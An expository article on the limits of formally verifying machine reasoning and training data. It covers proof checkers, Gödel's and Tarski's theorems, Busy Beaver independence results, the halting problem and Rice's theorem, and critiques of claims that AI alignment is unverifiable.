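# Limits on verifying machine reasoning and the data it learns from

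## What is being checked: proofs, programs, data and knowledge

Machines now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and answers to medical questions, often faster than anyone can read them. People who want to rely on this output can check the machine's reasoning or the data it learned from. If the machine sets out its argument as a formal proof, a much simpler program can check it line by line. The data is usually a very large body of text, which can be checked for errors, gaps in the record of where it came from, and signs of tampering. Proof checking comes from mathematical logic, and theorems in that field limit what it can do. The limits on checking data are more practical, mainly the size of the data and the fact that some people have reasons to corrupt it. Philosophers also ask when someone who has done the checking may claim to know that the machine's conclusion is true.

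### Proofs and proof checkers

A formal system is a fixed language with axioms and rules of inference, exact enough that a program can tell whether a given text is a proof. An axiom is a statement that anyone may write down without argument. A rule of inference is a licence to write down a new statement once certain others are already on the page. Here is a very small formal system. Its only sentences have the form "n is even", where n is a whole number. Its one axiom is "0 is even". Its one rule permits a step from "n is even" to "n + 2 is even". A proof that 4 is even takes three lines:

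1. 0 is even (axiom).
2. 2 is even (by the rule, from line 1).
3. 4 is even (by the rule, from line 2).

A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects such texts. For each line, it checks whether the text matches the axiom and, if not, whether an earlier line has a number smaller by two. The procedure does not depend on what "even" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* likewise requires of formal systems in general that an algorithm be able to recognise the axioms and any legitimate use of a rule. It follows that an algorithm can also recognise a proof.

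Mathematicians use much richer systems, usually through a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a program in which they write definitions, statements and proofs as code. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) puts the logical strength of Lean slightly above that of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Much of Lean's code helps people build proofs, but only a small core, the kernel, checks the steps. If a fault in the other code produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the short example of proving that b = a from the hypothesis that a = b. The user writes a short command, Lean expands it into a full proof, and the kernel checks that proof.

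Finding a proof is different from checking one. A crude search that works for any formal system is to have a program generate every possible text, shortest first, and run the checker on each. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it, though with an alphabet of a hundred characters there are already 10<sup>100</sup> texts of exactly fifty characters. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, and the person waiting never learns whether a proof exists. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for whether a text is a proof with a test for whether a statement is a theorem, meaning that it has a proof. Powerful systems of arithmetic usually have no test for theorems, even though they have one for proofs.

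### Sound, complete, decidable

A sound checker accepts only genuine proofs, and a sound system proves only true statements. Suppose we change the small system's rule to add 3 instead of 2. The text "0 is even, 3 is even" is now a proof, so a checker can accept it and still be sound. The system is no longer sound, because it proves the false statement that 3 is even.

Suppose instead that the rule stays the same and the axiom becomes "4 is even". Every provable statement is still true, but "2 is even" can no longer be proved. The system is sound but no longer complete, because a complete system, checker or verifier accepts every true claim. Logicians also call a system complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The two meanings coincide in a sound system with ordinary negation, because either the statement or its negation is true, and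 a sound system cannot prove the false one.

Some verifiers accept a small risk of error in exchange for speed. They put randomly chosen questions to a prover, the party that makes the claim, and judge by its replies. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define both properties for this setting. Let F\*(x) be the right answer to question x. The verifier is complete if some honest prover can always convince it of F\*(x), whatever x is. It is sound, with soundness error s, if for every prover, every x and every wrong answer y,

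Pr[the verifier accepts y as the answer to x] ≤ s.

"Every prover" includes one that knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. For six families of test problems, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) proves that the error s is below 2<sup>−23</sup>, or about one in 8.4 million.

Checking a proof requires a specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved, which may differ from what people meant. Avigad and colleagues illustrate the gap with multiplication. A theorem that "mul x y = mul y x" shows that the order of multiplication makes no difference only if "mul" is defined as multiplication. The kernel cannot check whether the definition matches what the author had in mind. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a resulting division of labour, in which an AI assistant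 helped write the Lean code and the human authors reviewed the statements.

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out mechanically. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact account of what such instructions can compute. The accounts turned out to be equivalent, so in principle the choice of programming language doesn't affect what can be computed. A question about all members of a class is decidable if one program answers it correctly, in finite time, for every member. The question "Is this text a proof in the small system?" is decidable. More surprisingly, a program can also decide the truth of any statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Mojżesz Presburger in 1929.

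Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable in this sense when no single program answers every question in the class correctly, though individual questions may still be easy. The definition refers to a class because for any single question there is always a program that gives the right answer. One program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of the two is correct, even if nobody knows which.

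A witness is a finite object, such as a proof or a counterexample, that can be checked mechanically to settle a claim. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that programs should return a witness with every answer. Its opening example concerns networks of points and lines, but it can be restated with dinner guests. Some pairs of guests have quarrelled, and the host wants to know whether two tables are enough to separate every such pair. If the answer is yes, the witness is a seating plan, which the host checks against the list of quarrels. If the answer is no, the witness is a ring of quarrels among an odd number of people, such as Anna with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Anna. Tables would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The host only needs to see that this ring rules out a seating, not how the program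 found it or that such a ring exists whenever two tables are not enough.

### Where a language model's answers come from

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it on a training corpus, the whole body of text or other data from which it learns, instead of writing its behaviour by hand. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in *Modular TTT* (2026), a paper on model design, use a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

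The training data for most commercial models is secret. The Allen Institute for AI published everything for its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example, though stronger models exist. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a first training stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Further training used example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards, some of them for answers that passed an automatic check. The developers then tested the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The same model can be very dependable on one kind of question and poor on another. One of the larger Olmo 3 models scored 96.2 out of 100 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 30.9 on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

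Next-token training rewards text that resembles the corpus and does not require proof. People mostly write down what they believe without deriving it from axioms. Some models, such as Olmo 3 Think, write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps are ordinary prose, which a proof checker cannot process. Amit and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may be persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

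A user or developer can, however, require the model to write its argument in a formal language. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that language models now prove problems in Lean at the level of international student olympiads. They also write proofs in large numbers. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, analysed 96 projects from a library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released. The proofs are often clumsy. About 40% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. Clumsiness doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, because the kernel checks only whether the steps are valid.

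### Three questions for one model

Suppose a user puts the following to a language model:

- (a) Prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.
- (b) Will this program ever delete a file outside its own folder?
- (c) What daily dose of this drug is safe for this patient?

The model can supply a witness for the theorem. If one number is 2j and the other is 2k, their sum is 2(j + k), which is also even. When this argument is written in Lean, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and the user doesn't need to know how the model found it. This short argument covers infinitely many pairs of numbers.

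For the program question, a "yes" is easier to check than a "never". The model can support a "yes" with an input that triggers the deletion, and the user can test it by running the program on a spare machine. A "never" covers every possible input and every moment of a run that may have no end, so even a million harmless runs leave all the others untested. As McConnell and colleagues put it, "testing does not show the absence of bugs". Sometimes a proof is easy, as when the program contains no instruction capable of deleting anything. But the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, is the classic reason to doubt that any method can produce a proof for every harmless program.

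For a drug dose, a proof is easy to produce but settles little. Suppose a model answers "40 milligrams" for an invented drug because the limit is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the patient weighs 80 kilograms. A proof checker can confirm that 40 follows from these premises. It would also confirm 400 if a misprint in the corpus had led the model to start from 5 milligrams per kilogram. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) states that "what the kernel certifies is a conditional", meaning that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. The limit is a fact about human bodies that researchers measured and the model learned from text in its training corpus. Checking it requires examining that data and the measurements behind it.

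### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say they have verified a machine's output may mean that this answer is right, that the system is always right, or that we know it is right. In the notation of *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), f is the model and g is the true function from questions to answers. This answer is right if f(x) = g(x) for the question x that the user asked, and the system is always right if f(x) = g(x) for every possible question x.

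Benchmark scores establish neither. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. Formally, such a score estimates an average: the model is α-correct if

Pr[the model's answer to x is F\*(x)] ≥ α,

where x is drawn at random from some stated range of questions. This is a measure of reliability, the frequency with which a process gives true answers over a given range. A reliability of 90% means about 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000, and the figure gives Bob no way to tell whether his is one of them. It may not even apply to him, if his question is unlike those in the benchmark.

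If the model supplies a witness that proves its answer to a sound verifier, Bob has good grounds to accept 42 however often the model fails elsewhere. The model's average accuracy cannot give him those grounds. McConnell and colleagues recommend witnesses because it is often easy to show that a particular output is correct, but hard to show that a complicated program is correct throughout. They also point out that a program may never err even though nobody, including its programmer, is certain of that.

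Knowledge involves a person and that person's grounds for believing a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis before turning to its critics. On that analysis, a person knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. True belief alone is not enough, because a person can have one by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers who say that a lucky guess is not knowledge. Suppose the model uses the misprinted limit of 5 milligrams per kilogram and also misreads the patient's weight as 8 kilograms. It answers 40 milligrams, which is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel out. A nurse who believes the answer because it appeared on the screen has a true belief by luck.

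The question is how much checking proofs and data can establish beyond "this answer is right". For the program, someone would have to vouch for infinitely many runs, and for the dose, someone would have to vouch for a premise learned from trillions of tokens. Even for the theorem, where we have a proof to check, we still need to ask what the user has to trust besides the proof.

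## What Gödel's theorems rule out

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of formal systems. People sometimes wrongly cite them as proof that nobody can formally verify a machine's reasoning. The theorems do mean that a proof checker will never receive proofs of certain truths. Explaining the mistake requires the exact statements of the theorems and some idea of how their proofs work.

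### The first theorem

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first incompleteness theorem, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, is this:

Let F be a consistent formal system whose axioms a program can list and that contains enough arithmetic. Then there is a statement in the language of F that F neither proves nor disproves.

A theory needs very little arithmetic for the theorem to apply. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, is sufficient. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, adds induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory can express all of this in terms of sets, so the theorem applies to it too.

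Gödel's theorem needs each of its hypotheses. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless. If we took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the system would be consistent and complete, but no program could list its axioms and nobody could check a proof in it. Presburger showed that arithmetic without multiplication is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less obvious exception. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete and decidable, and so is elementary Euclidean geometry. Gödel's theorem would therefore not apply to a machine that only proved theorems of that geometry.

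### How the proof goes

Gödel first turned formulas into numbers. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, then "0 = 0" becomes 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method gives each proof a number. Checking a proof is a mechanical computation, and even Robinson arithmetic can carry out any particular finite computation. There is therefore a formula Proof(x, y) that F proves when x is the number of a proof of formula number y, and refutes otherwise. The formula "some x satisfies Proof(x, y)", written Prov(y), then expresses that formula number y has a proof.

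The next ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any property A that the language can express, it supplies a sentence D, with number d, such that F proves

D if and only if A(d).

We build D by filling the blank in a formula with the formula's own number. Let B(x) be the formula "filling the blank in formula number x with x gives a sentence that has property A", and let b be the number of B. D is the sentence B(b), which we get by filling the blank in B with b. It is true exactly when filling the blank in formula number b with b gives a sentence that has property A, and that sentence is D itself.

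Now let A be the property of having no proof in F. The lemma gives a sentence G, with number g, such that F proves

G if and only if not Prov(g).

The diagonal lemma guarantees only that the Gödel sentence G and the statement "G has no proof" are either both true or both false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about popular accounts that describe G as a statement about its own unprovability.

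Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and F can prove this by computation, so F proves Prov(g). But F also proves that G implies "not Prov(g)", so F proves "not Prov(g)" as well and is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that F proves the negation of G, and so proves Prov(g). We have just seen that no proof of G exists, and F can prove for each number that it does not code one. F would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on. This is a defect but not a contradiction, because no single proof in F can go through all the numbers. Gödel therefore needed a separate assumption that F does not have this defect.

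Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, R. F proves that R is true if and only if, for every proof of R, there is a proof of R's negation with a smaller number. If F were consistent and proved R, with a proof numbered n, then none of the finitely many numbers below n would code a proof of the negation. F could prove this case by case, so it would also prove that R is false. If F were consistent and proved the negation, with a proof numbered m, then no number up to m would code a proof of R. F could prove this too, so it would prove that any proof of R has a number larger than m, which makes R true. In both cases F would prove R and its negation, so a consistent F can prove neither.

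If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G has no proof in F, which is what makes G true. Adding G to the axioms gives a larger system that proves G in one line. But that system has a new Gödel sentence, and no list of further axioms that a program could generate will make it complete and keep it consistent.

### Truth and consistency

Gödel first reached incompleteness through a result about truth that is now usually named after Tarski. Suppose the language of F had a formula True(x) such that F proved, for every sentence A with number a, "True(a) if and only if A". Applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)" gives a sentence L, with number l, for which F proves "L if and only if not True(l)". The two equivalences contradict each other, so a consistent F has no such formula. By a similar argument, no formula in the language of arithmetic is satisfied by exactly the numbers of the true arithmetical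 sentences.

Tarski's theorem rules out a formal test that separates true statements from false ones. A formula of arithmetic can define any set that a program can decide, so a program that recognised every arithmetical truth and rejected every falsehood would give us the formula that the theorem excludes. The theorem doesn't apply to a proof checker, which tests whether a proof is valid rather than whether a statement is true. It also allows partial tests. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one, and arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed level of complexity.

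Let Con(F) be the formula stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove Con(F). The argument that a consistent F cannot prove G is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

The second theorem needs somewhat more arithmetic than the first, and it depends on how the formula expresses provability. Suppose a proof counts only if no proof of the opposite conclusion has a smaller number. In a consistent system, this definition admits exactly the same proofs as the usual one. Yet F can prove its own "consistency" stated this way, because the definition already excludes any proof that contradicts a lower-numbered one.

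The consistency of Peano arithmetic is thus a definite statement about numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot prove (if it is consistent). Other systems can prove it. Set theory, for example, constructs the whole numbers as a set and shows that the axioms are true of them. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that assumes less. He used induction along an ordering that continues past 0, 1, 2, … through further infinite stages up to a point called ε<sub>0</sub>. In outline, he showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another that is lower in the ordering, and so on without end. The ordering allows no endless descent, so no such proof exists. Apart from this induction principle, Gentzen's assumptions are weaker than Peano arithmetic, so his system as a whole is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic.

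Peano arithmetic also cannot prove some statements that don't mention proofs. One example concerns sequences that start with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 as well. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result the same way in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this result.

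### Small machines that set theory cannot settle

A program can serve the same purpose as the Gödel sentence. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine that searches through a theory's proofs and stops if it finds a proof that the machine itself never stops. If the theory is sound, the machine runs forever, because if it stopped, the theory would have proved something false. But the theory cannot prove that the machine runs forever, because the machine would find that proof and stop.

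Researchers have competed to make such machines small, measuring size by the number of states in a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple computer that moves along a tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. For each state, a fixed table specifies what the machine writes on the current square, which way it moves and which state it enters next. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example for standard set theory, with 7,910 states. Later designs search directly for a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory and stop if they find one. Such a machine never stops exactly when set theory is consistent, so set theory cannot prove that the machine never stops unless set theory is inconsistent.

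The record stood at 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page maintained by enthusiasts and researchers, lists the current record as 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and formalized the result in Rocq with help from the language model Claude. The wiki relies partly on self-reported results, but the last three records come with proofs that anyone can check by computer. The 7,910-state machine is less well supported because it depends on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof.

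More can be proved about small machines than one might expect. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before stopping, among those that start on a tape of zeros and eventually stop. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program can compute. Even so, Briggs, Deka and colleagues (2025) proved in the Coq proof assistant, now called Rocq, that S(5) = 47,176,870.

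There are some ten trillion five-state machines. The Busy Beaver Challenge, the collaboration behind the proof, used symmetries and pruning to cut these to 181,385,789 (slides, 2025). The team then wrote six programs called deciders, each of which takes a machine and returns "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". No decider works on every machine, but together they dealt with all except 13, which people proved one at a time. The result is that any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps from a blank tape will run forever. The July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean and that the last two machines were done by 25 July, so the proof has now been checked in a second, separately built proof assistant.

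Set theory cannot establish the value of S(215), because a proof of that value could be extended to a proof that Reshetnikov's machine never stops, which is impossible in set theory. The extended proof would follow the machine for S(215) steps and show that it was still running. The smallest n for which set theory cannot establish S(n) is therefore somewhere from 6 to 215, and Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. Even S(6) is unknown, although the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* reports a clear increase in the number of six-state machines solved and attributes much of it to AI solvers.

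### From Gödel to "AI reasoning cannot be verified"

Written out in steps, the popular argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine that reasons formally reasons in some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, a program can list its axioms, and it contains enough arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, some true statement has no proof in F.
4. So some of the machine's reasoning in F is impossible to verify.
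5. So nobody can formally verify AI reasoning.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. If a statement has no proof in F, the machine cannot have written one in F, so there is nothing to verify. Any proof that the machine does write in F can still be checked. Gödel's own argument depends on this, because the formula Proof(x, y) exists only because checking a proof is mechanical. *Synthetic Undecidability and Incompleteness of First-Order Axiom Systems in Coq* (Kirst and Hermes, 2021) even uses a proof assistant to verify incompleteness results for Peano arithmetic and set theory. Step 5 also generalizes without justification from some of the reasoning to all of it.

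The first two steps are also doubtful if the machine is a language model. A model that writes ordinary prose doesn't work from a fixed list of axioms and rules, and it may well contradict itself from one answer to the next. The theorem applies to the formal system behind the checker, but not directly to the model. Torkel Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) is largely about mistakes of this sort, including attempts to find Gödelian incompleteness in constitutions and religious texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends it as an informal but reliable guide.

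The theorem does limit which programs can be proved harmless. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in set theory and delete a file outside its own folder if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the program is harmless, but no proof in set theory can show this. A user who insists on a proof will have to accept a stronger system, along with any doubts about that system. Most programs that people care about are nothing like this. No general method can correctly sort all programs into harmless and harmful, but that limit follows from Rice's theorem rather than Gödel's.

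By the second theorem, a checker's formal system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The checker's verdicts are only as reliable as that system, so every proof it verifies rests on something unproved. The same is true of proofs that people write and read, and it gives no particular reason to suspect the system. Franzén points out that a consistency proof from inside the system would not reassure anyone who had real doubts, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem also leaves open whether some other argument could convince us that the system is consistent, and most mathematicians think that several do for Peano arithmetic.

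### Two ways around the second theorem

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks that the second theorem rules out less than people usually assume. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he goes back to David Hilbert, who set out in the 1920s to prove mathematics consistent. On Artemov's account, Hilbert understood consistency as an endless series of statements, each stating that one particular derivation does not end in a contradiction. Con(PA), the consistency formula for Peano arithmetic, compresses this series into a single statement about all numbers.

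Artemov argues that the single statement Con(PA) is stronger than the series. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". By the second theorem, Con(PA) is false in some of these structures, because one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". That element doesn't correspond to any finite text, so in Artemov's view it has nothing to do with whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

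He proves the series with what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a program s that takes any number x and constructs a proof that x does not code a derivation of 0 = 1, and a single proof in Peano arithmetic that s succeeds for every x. Given a derivation, s finds an upper limit on the complexity of its formulas, then uses the definition of truth for sentences up to that complexity, which Tarski's theorem permits. The axioms in the derivation are true by this definition, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true, so the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. Different derivations may need different definitions of truth, but the method is always the same, and Peano arithmetic can prove that it works.

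Even so, Con(PA) remains unprovable in Peano arithmetic (PA). PA proves "for every x, there is a proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", but it cannot conclude "no x codes a proof of 0 = 1", because that step requires proving that whatever PA proves is true. The formal requirement can also be met by a trick. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) describes a program that tests whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the program writes out the computation as a proof. If it does, the program derives whatever it needs from the contradiction. PA proves that this program always succeeds too, but that gives no reason to believe PA is consistent. Artemov therefore also requires a convincing informal argument, and uses the formal version to certify that the argument relies on no outside assumptions. He replies to critics that the traditional view needs a similar judgment to rule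 out artificial definitions like Rosser's.

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each observed that Peano arithmetic cannot give a selector proof of consistency for any theory that includes both Peano arithmetic and Con(PA). Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, calls this a "firm upper limit" on the programme, but shows that infinitely many sound extensions of Peano arithmetic fall below it. Set theory is above that limit, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove set theory consistent even in Artemov's sense.

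People disagree more about what the result means than about the mathematics. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits an earlier version with vindicating Hilbert's programme "to some extent". Artemov now claims that his work removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. That seems too strong, because his argument that the methods of Peano arithmetic never lead to a contradiction uses those same methods. It is attractive to someone who already accepts them, but it shouldn't persuade someone who doubts them.

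Dan Willard instead weakened the system until it could safely assert its own consistency. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) adds an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the system's axioms, including this one. The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write for any ordinary system, but in a strong system Gödel's argument applies and the axiom produces a contradiction. Willard's systems avoid this because they lack some of the strength that Gödel's argument requires, yet they still prove counterparts of all the theorems of Peano arithmetic that have the form "every number passes this check".

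Willard's systems mainly give up multiplication. They can express that x times y equals z, but those that prove every two numbers have a sum cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that adding this assumption makes the construction fail, though the construction is compatible with a version of a computer's floating-point multiplication. The systems' statement of consistency also covers only proofs by semantic tableau, a method that assumes the negation of a statement and breaks it into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. If the method may use "A or not A" as an axiom for any sentence A, instead of deriving it each time, some proofs become much shorter, and that is enough to make the second theorem apply again. The statement of consistency is itself an axiom,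 so the reason to believe it has to come from Willard's own proof, which he gives from outside the system. Lean proves that any two whole numbers have a product, so it cannot avoid the second theorem this way.

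## What no program can decide about other programs

Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove. In 1936, Alan Turing showed a related limit on what programs can determine about other programs. It applies to questions such as whether a program will ever delete a file outside its own folder. Turing's theorem doesn't imply that nobody can verify an advanced AI system, though some authors conclude that it does. Checking even a modest neural network can take too long, but for a different reason.

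### The halting problem

Suppose someone had a program H that could always tell whether a program stops. H takes the text of any program P and any input x. It always finishes, and it prints "halts" if P eventually stops on x and "runs forever" if P doesn't. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and does the following:

1. Run H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
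2. If H prints "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If H prints "runs forever", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H prints "halts" and stops if H prints "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H is supposed to do.

The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it also applies if H contains a trained neural network. If P stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see that it does, but waiting never establishes that P will run forever. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that Turing's own version was about whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent.

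### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost anything people might want to know about what a program computes, meaning the answer, if any, that it gives to each input. A property of what programs compute is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is this:

No program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of what it computes.

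The theorem applies to properties of a program's output, such as "never recommends more than 50 milligrams", but not to properties of its text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines".

The proof shows that a program deciding such a property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property, and choose some program Q that has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a program N that takes an input y, runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs Q on y. We can write N without knowing whether M halts, because we only have to combine the code of M and Q. If M halts on w, N gives the same output as Q on every input and so has the property. If M runs forever on w, N runs forever on every input and so lacks it. Deciding whether N has the property would therefore decide whether M halts on w. If the looping program has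 the property instead, choose a Q that lacks it and swap the two conclusions.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover the deletion of files, because two programs can give the same answers while only one of them deletes something. Kang and Kim therefore use the same construction directly. They take a program Q that deletes a forbidden file and put a simulation of M in front of it. The combined program deletes the file exactly when M halts, provided that the simulation deletes nothing itself and doesn't prevent Q from deleting the file. So no program can sort all programs into those that will delete the file and those that won't.

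### A program that looks for a counterexample

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Someone could write a program that goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, trying every pair of smaller primes. If the program ever reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it deletes a file outside its own folder. Otherwise it goes on to the next number.

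The program would take about a dozen lines, and a student could understand all of them. On a computer with unlimited memory, it is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Computers have checked the conjecture only up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

Suppose a program halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Whether it halts is a single question, so it can't be undecidable, and a proof of the conjecture would settle it. But a method that could decide whether every program halts would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other open conjecture whose counterexamples a program can search for.

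If the program is harmful, the first even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes is a finite witness, which anyone could confirm by trying finitely many pairs. Every harmful program has a witness that can be checked in this way, consisting of an input and a number of steps after which the violation has occurred. Logicians call a claim Σ<sub>1</sub> if it has the form "some w passes this check", where a program can carry out the check. An example is "This program can delete the file". A Π<sub>1</sub> claim has the form "every w passes this check", as in "This program never deletes the file", and no single run establishes it.

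No system of mechanically checkable certificates can cover every harmless program and no harmful one. If one did, we could take any program and search for a violation and a certificate at the same time. One search would have to succeed, and that would decide a question we have just shown to be undecidable. Proofs of harmlessness in a sound formal system can be checked mechanically, and no harmful program has one. So in any such system some harmless programs have no proof of harmlessness, which is another way to show that these systems are incomplete.

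### Why a better guesser doesn't remove the limit

A language model might be very good at guessing which inputs will break a program. Kang and Kim examine whether this helps. They combine a proposer, which suggests inputs one at a time, with a checker that tests each one. The proposer can be any program that always produces its next input, including a model trained on every known attack. The search returns "unsafe" if an input causes a violation, or "no violation found" if it reaches its budget of inputs first.

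An "unsafe" verdict is always correct, because the search has found a violation. But treating "no violation found" as "safe" gives the wrong answer for infinitely many programs. Suppose it were wrong for only finitely many. A new program could store those exceptions in a table, check the table first, and use the search for everything else. It would then classify every program correctly, which is impossible. This argument works even if nobody knows which programs belong in the table.

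A better proposer finds more of the existing violations within a given budget. If there are none, every candidate fails, and the record of failures looks the same as if a violation existed but the proposer had not yet reached it.

A search could be wrong about infinitely many programs and still be right about every program that anyone will ever write. But the theorem means that a search that finds nothing doesn't prove a program is safe, unless someone has shown how far the search needs to go. This is possible when, for example, a program accepts only a thousand different inputs and always stops within a minute.

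### From all programs to one AI system

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a truly general AI must be able to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can certify that it is safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

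Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for every program. It doesn't rule out verifying one program, or a few versions of it, which is what a developer wants to do. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle check a single fixed, finite system. His conclusion relies on two further arguments, about hardware and about self-modification.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita applies this theorem to hardware by treating the structures as possible hardware configurations. But a developer needs a guarantee for the machines that will run the system, not for finite machines of every size. If the system rewrites itself on a machine with fixed memory, the new version is still one of that machine's finitely many states.

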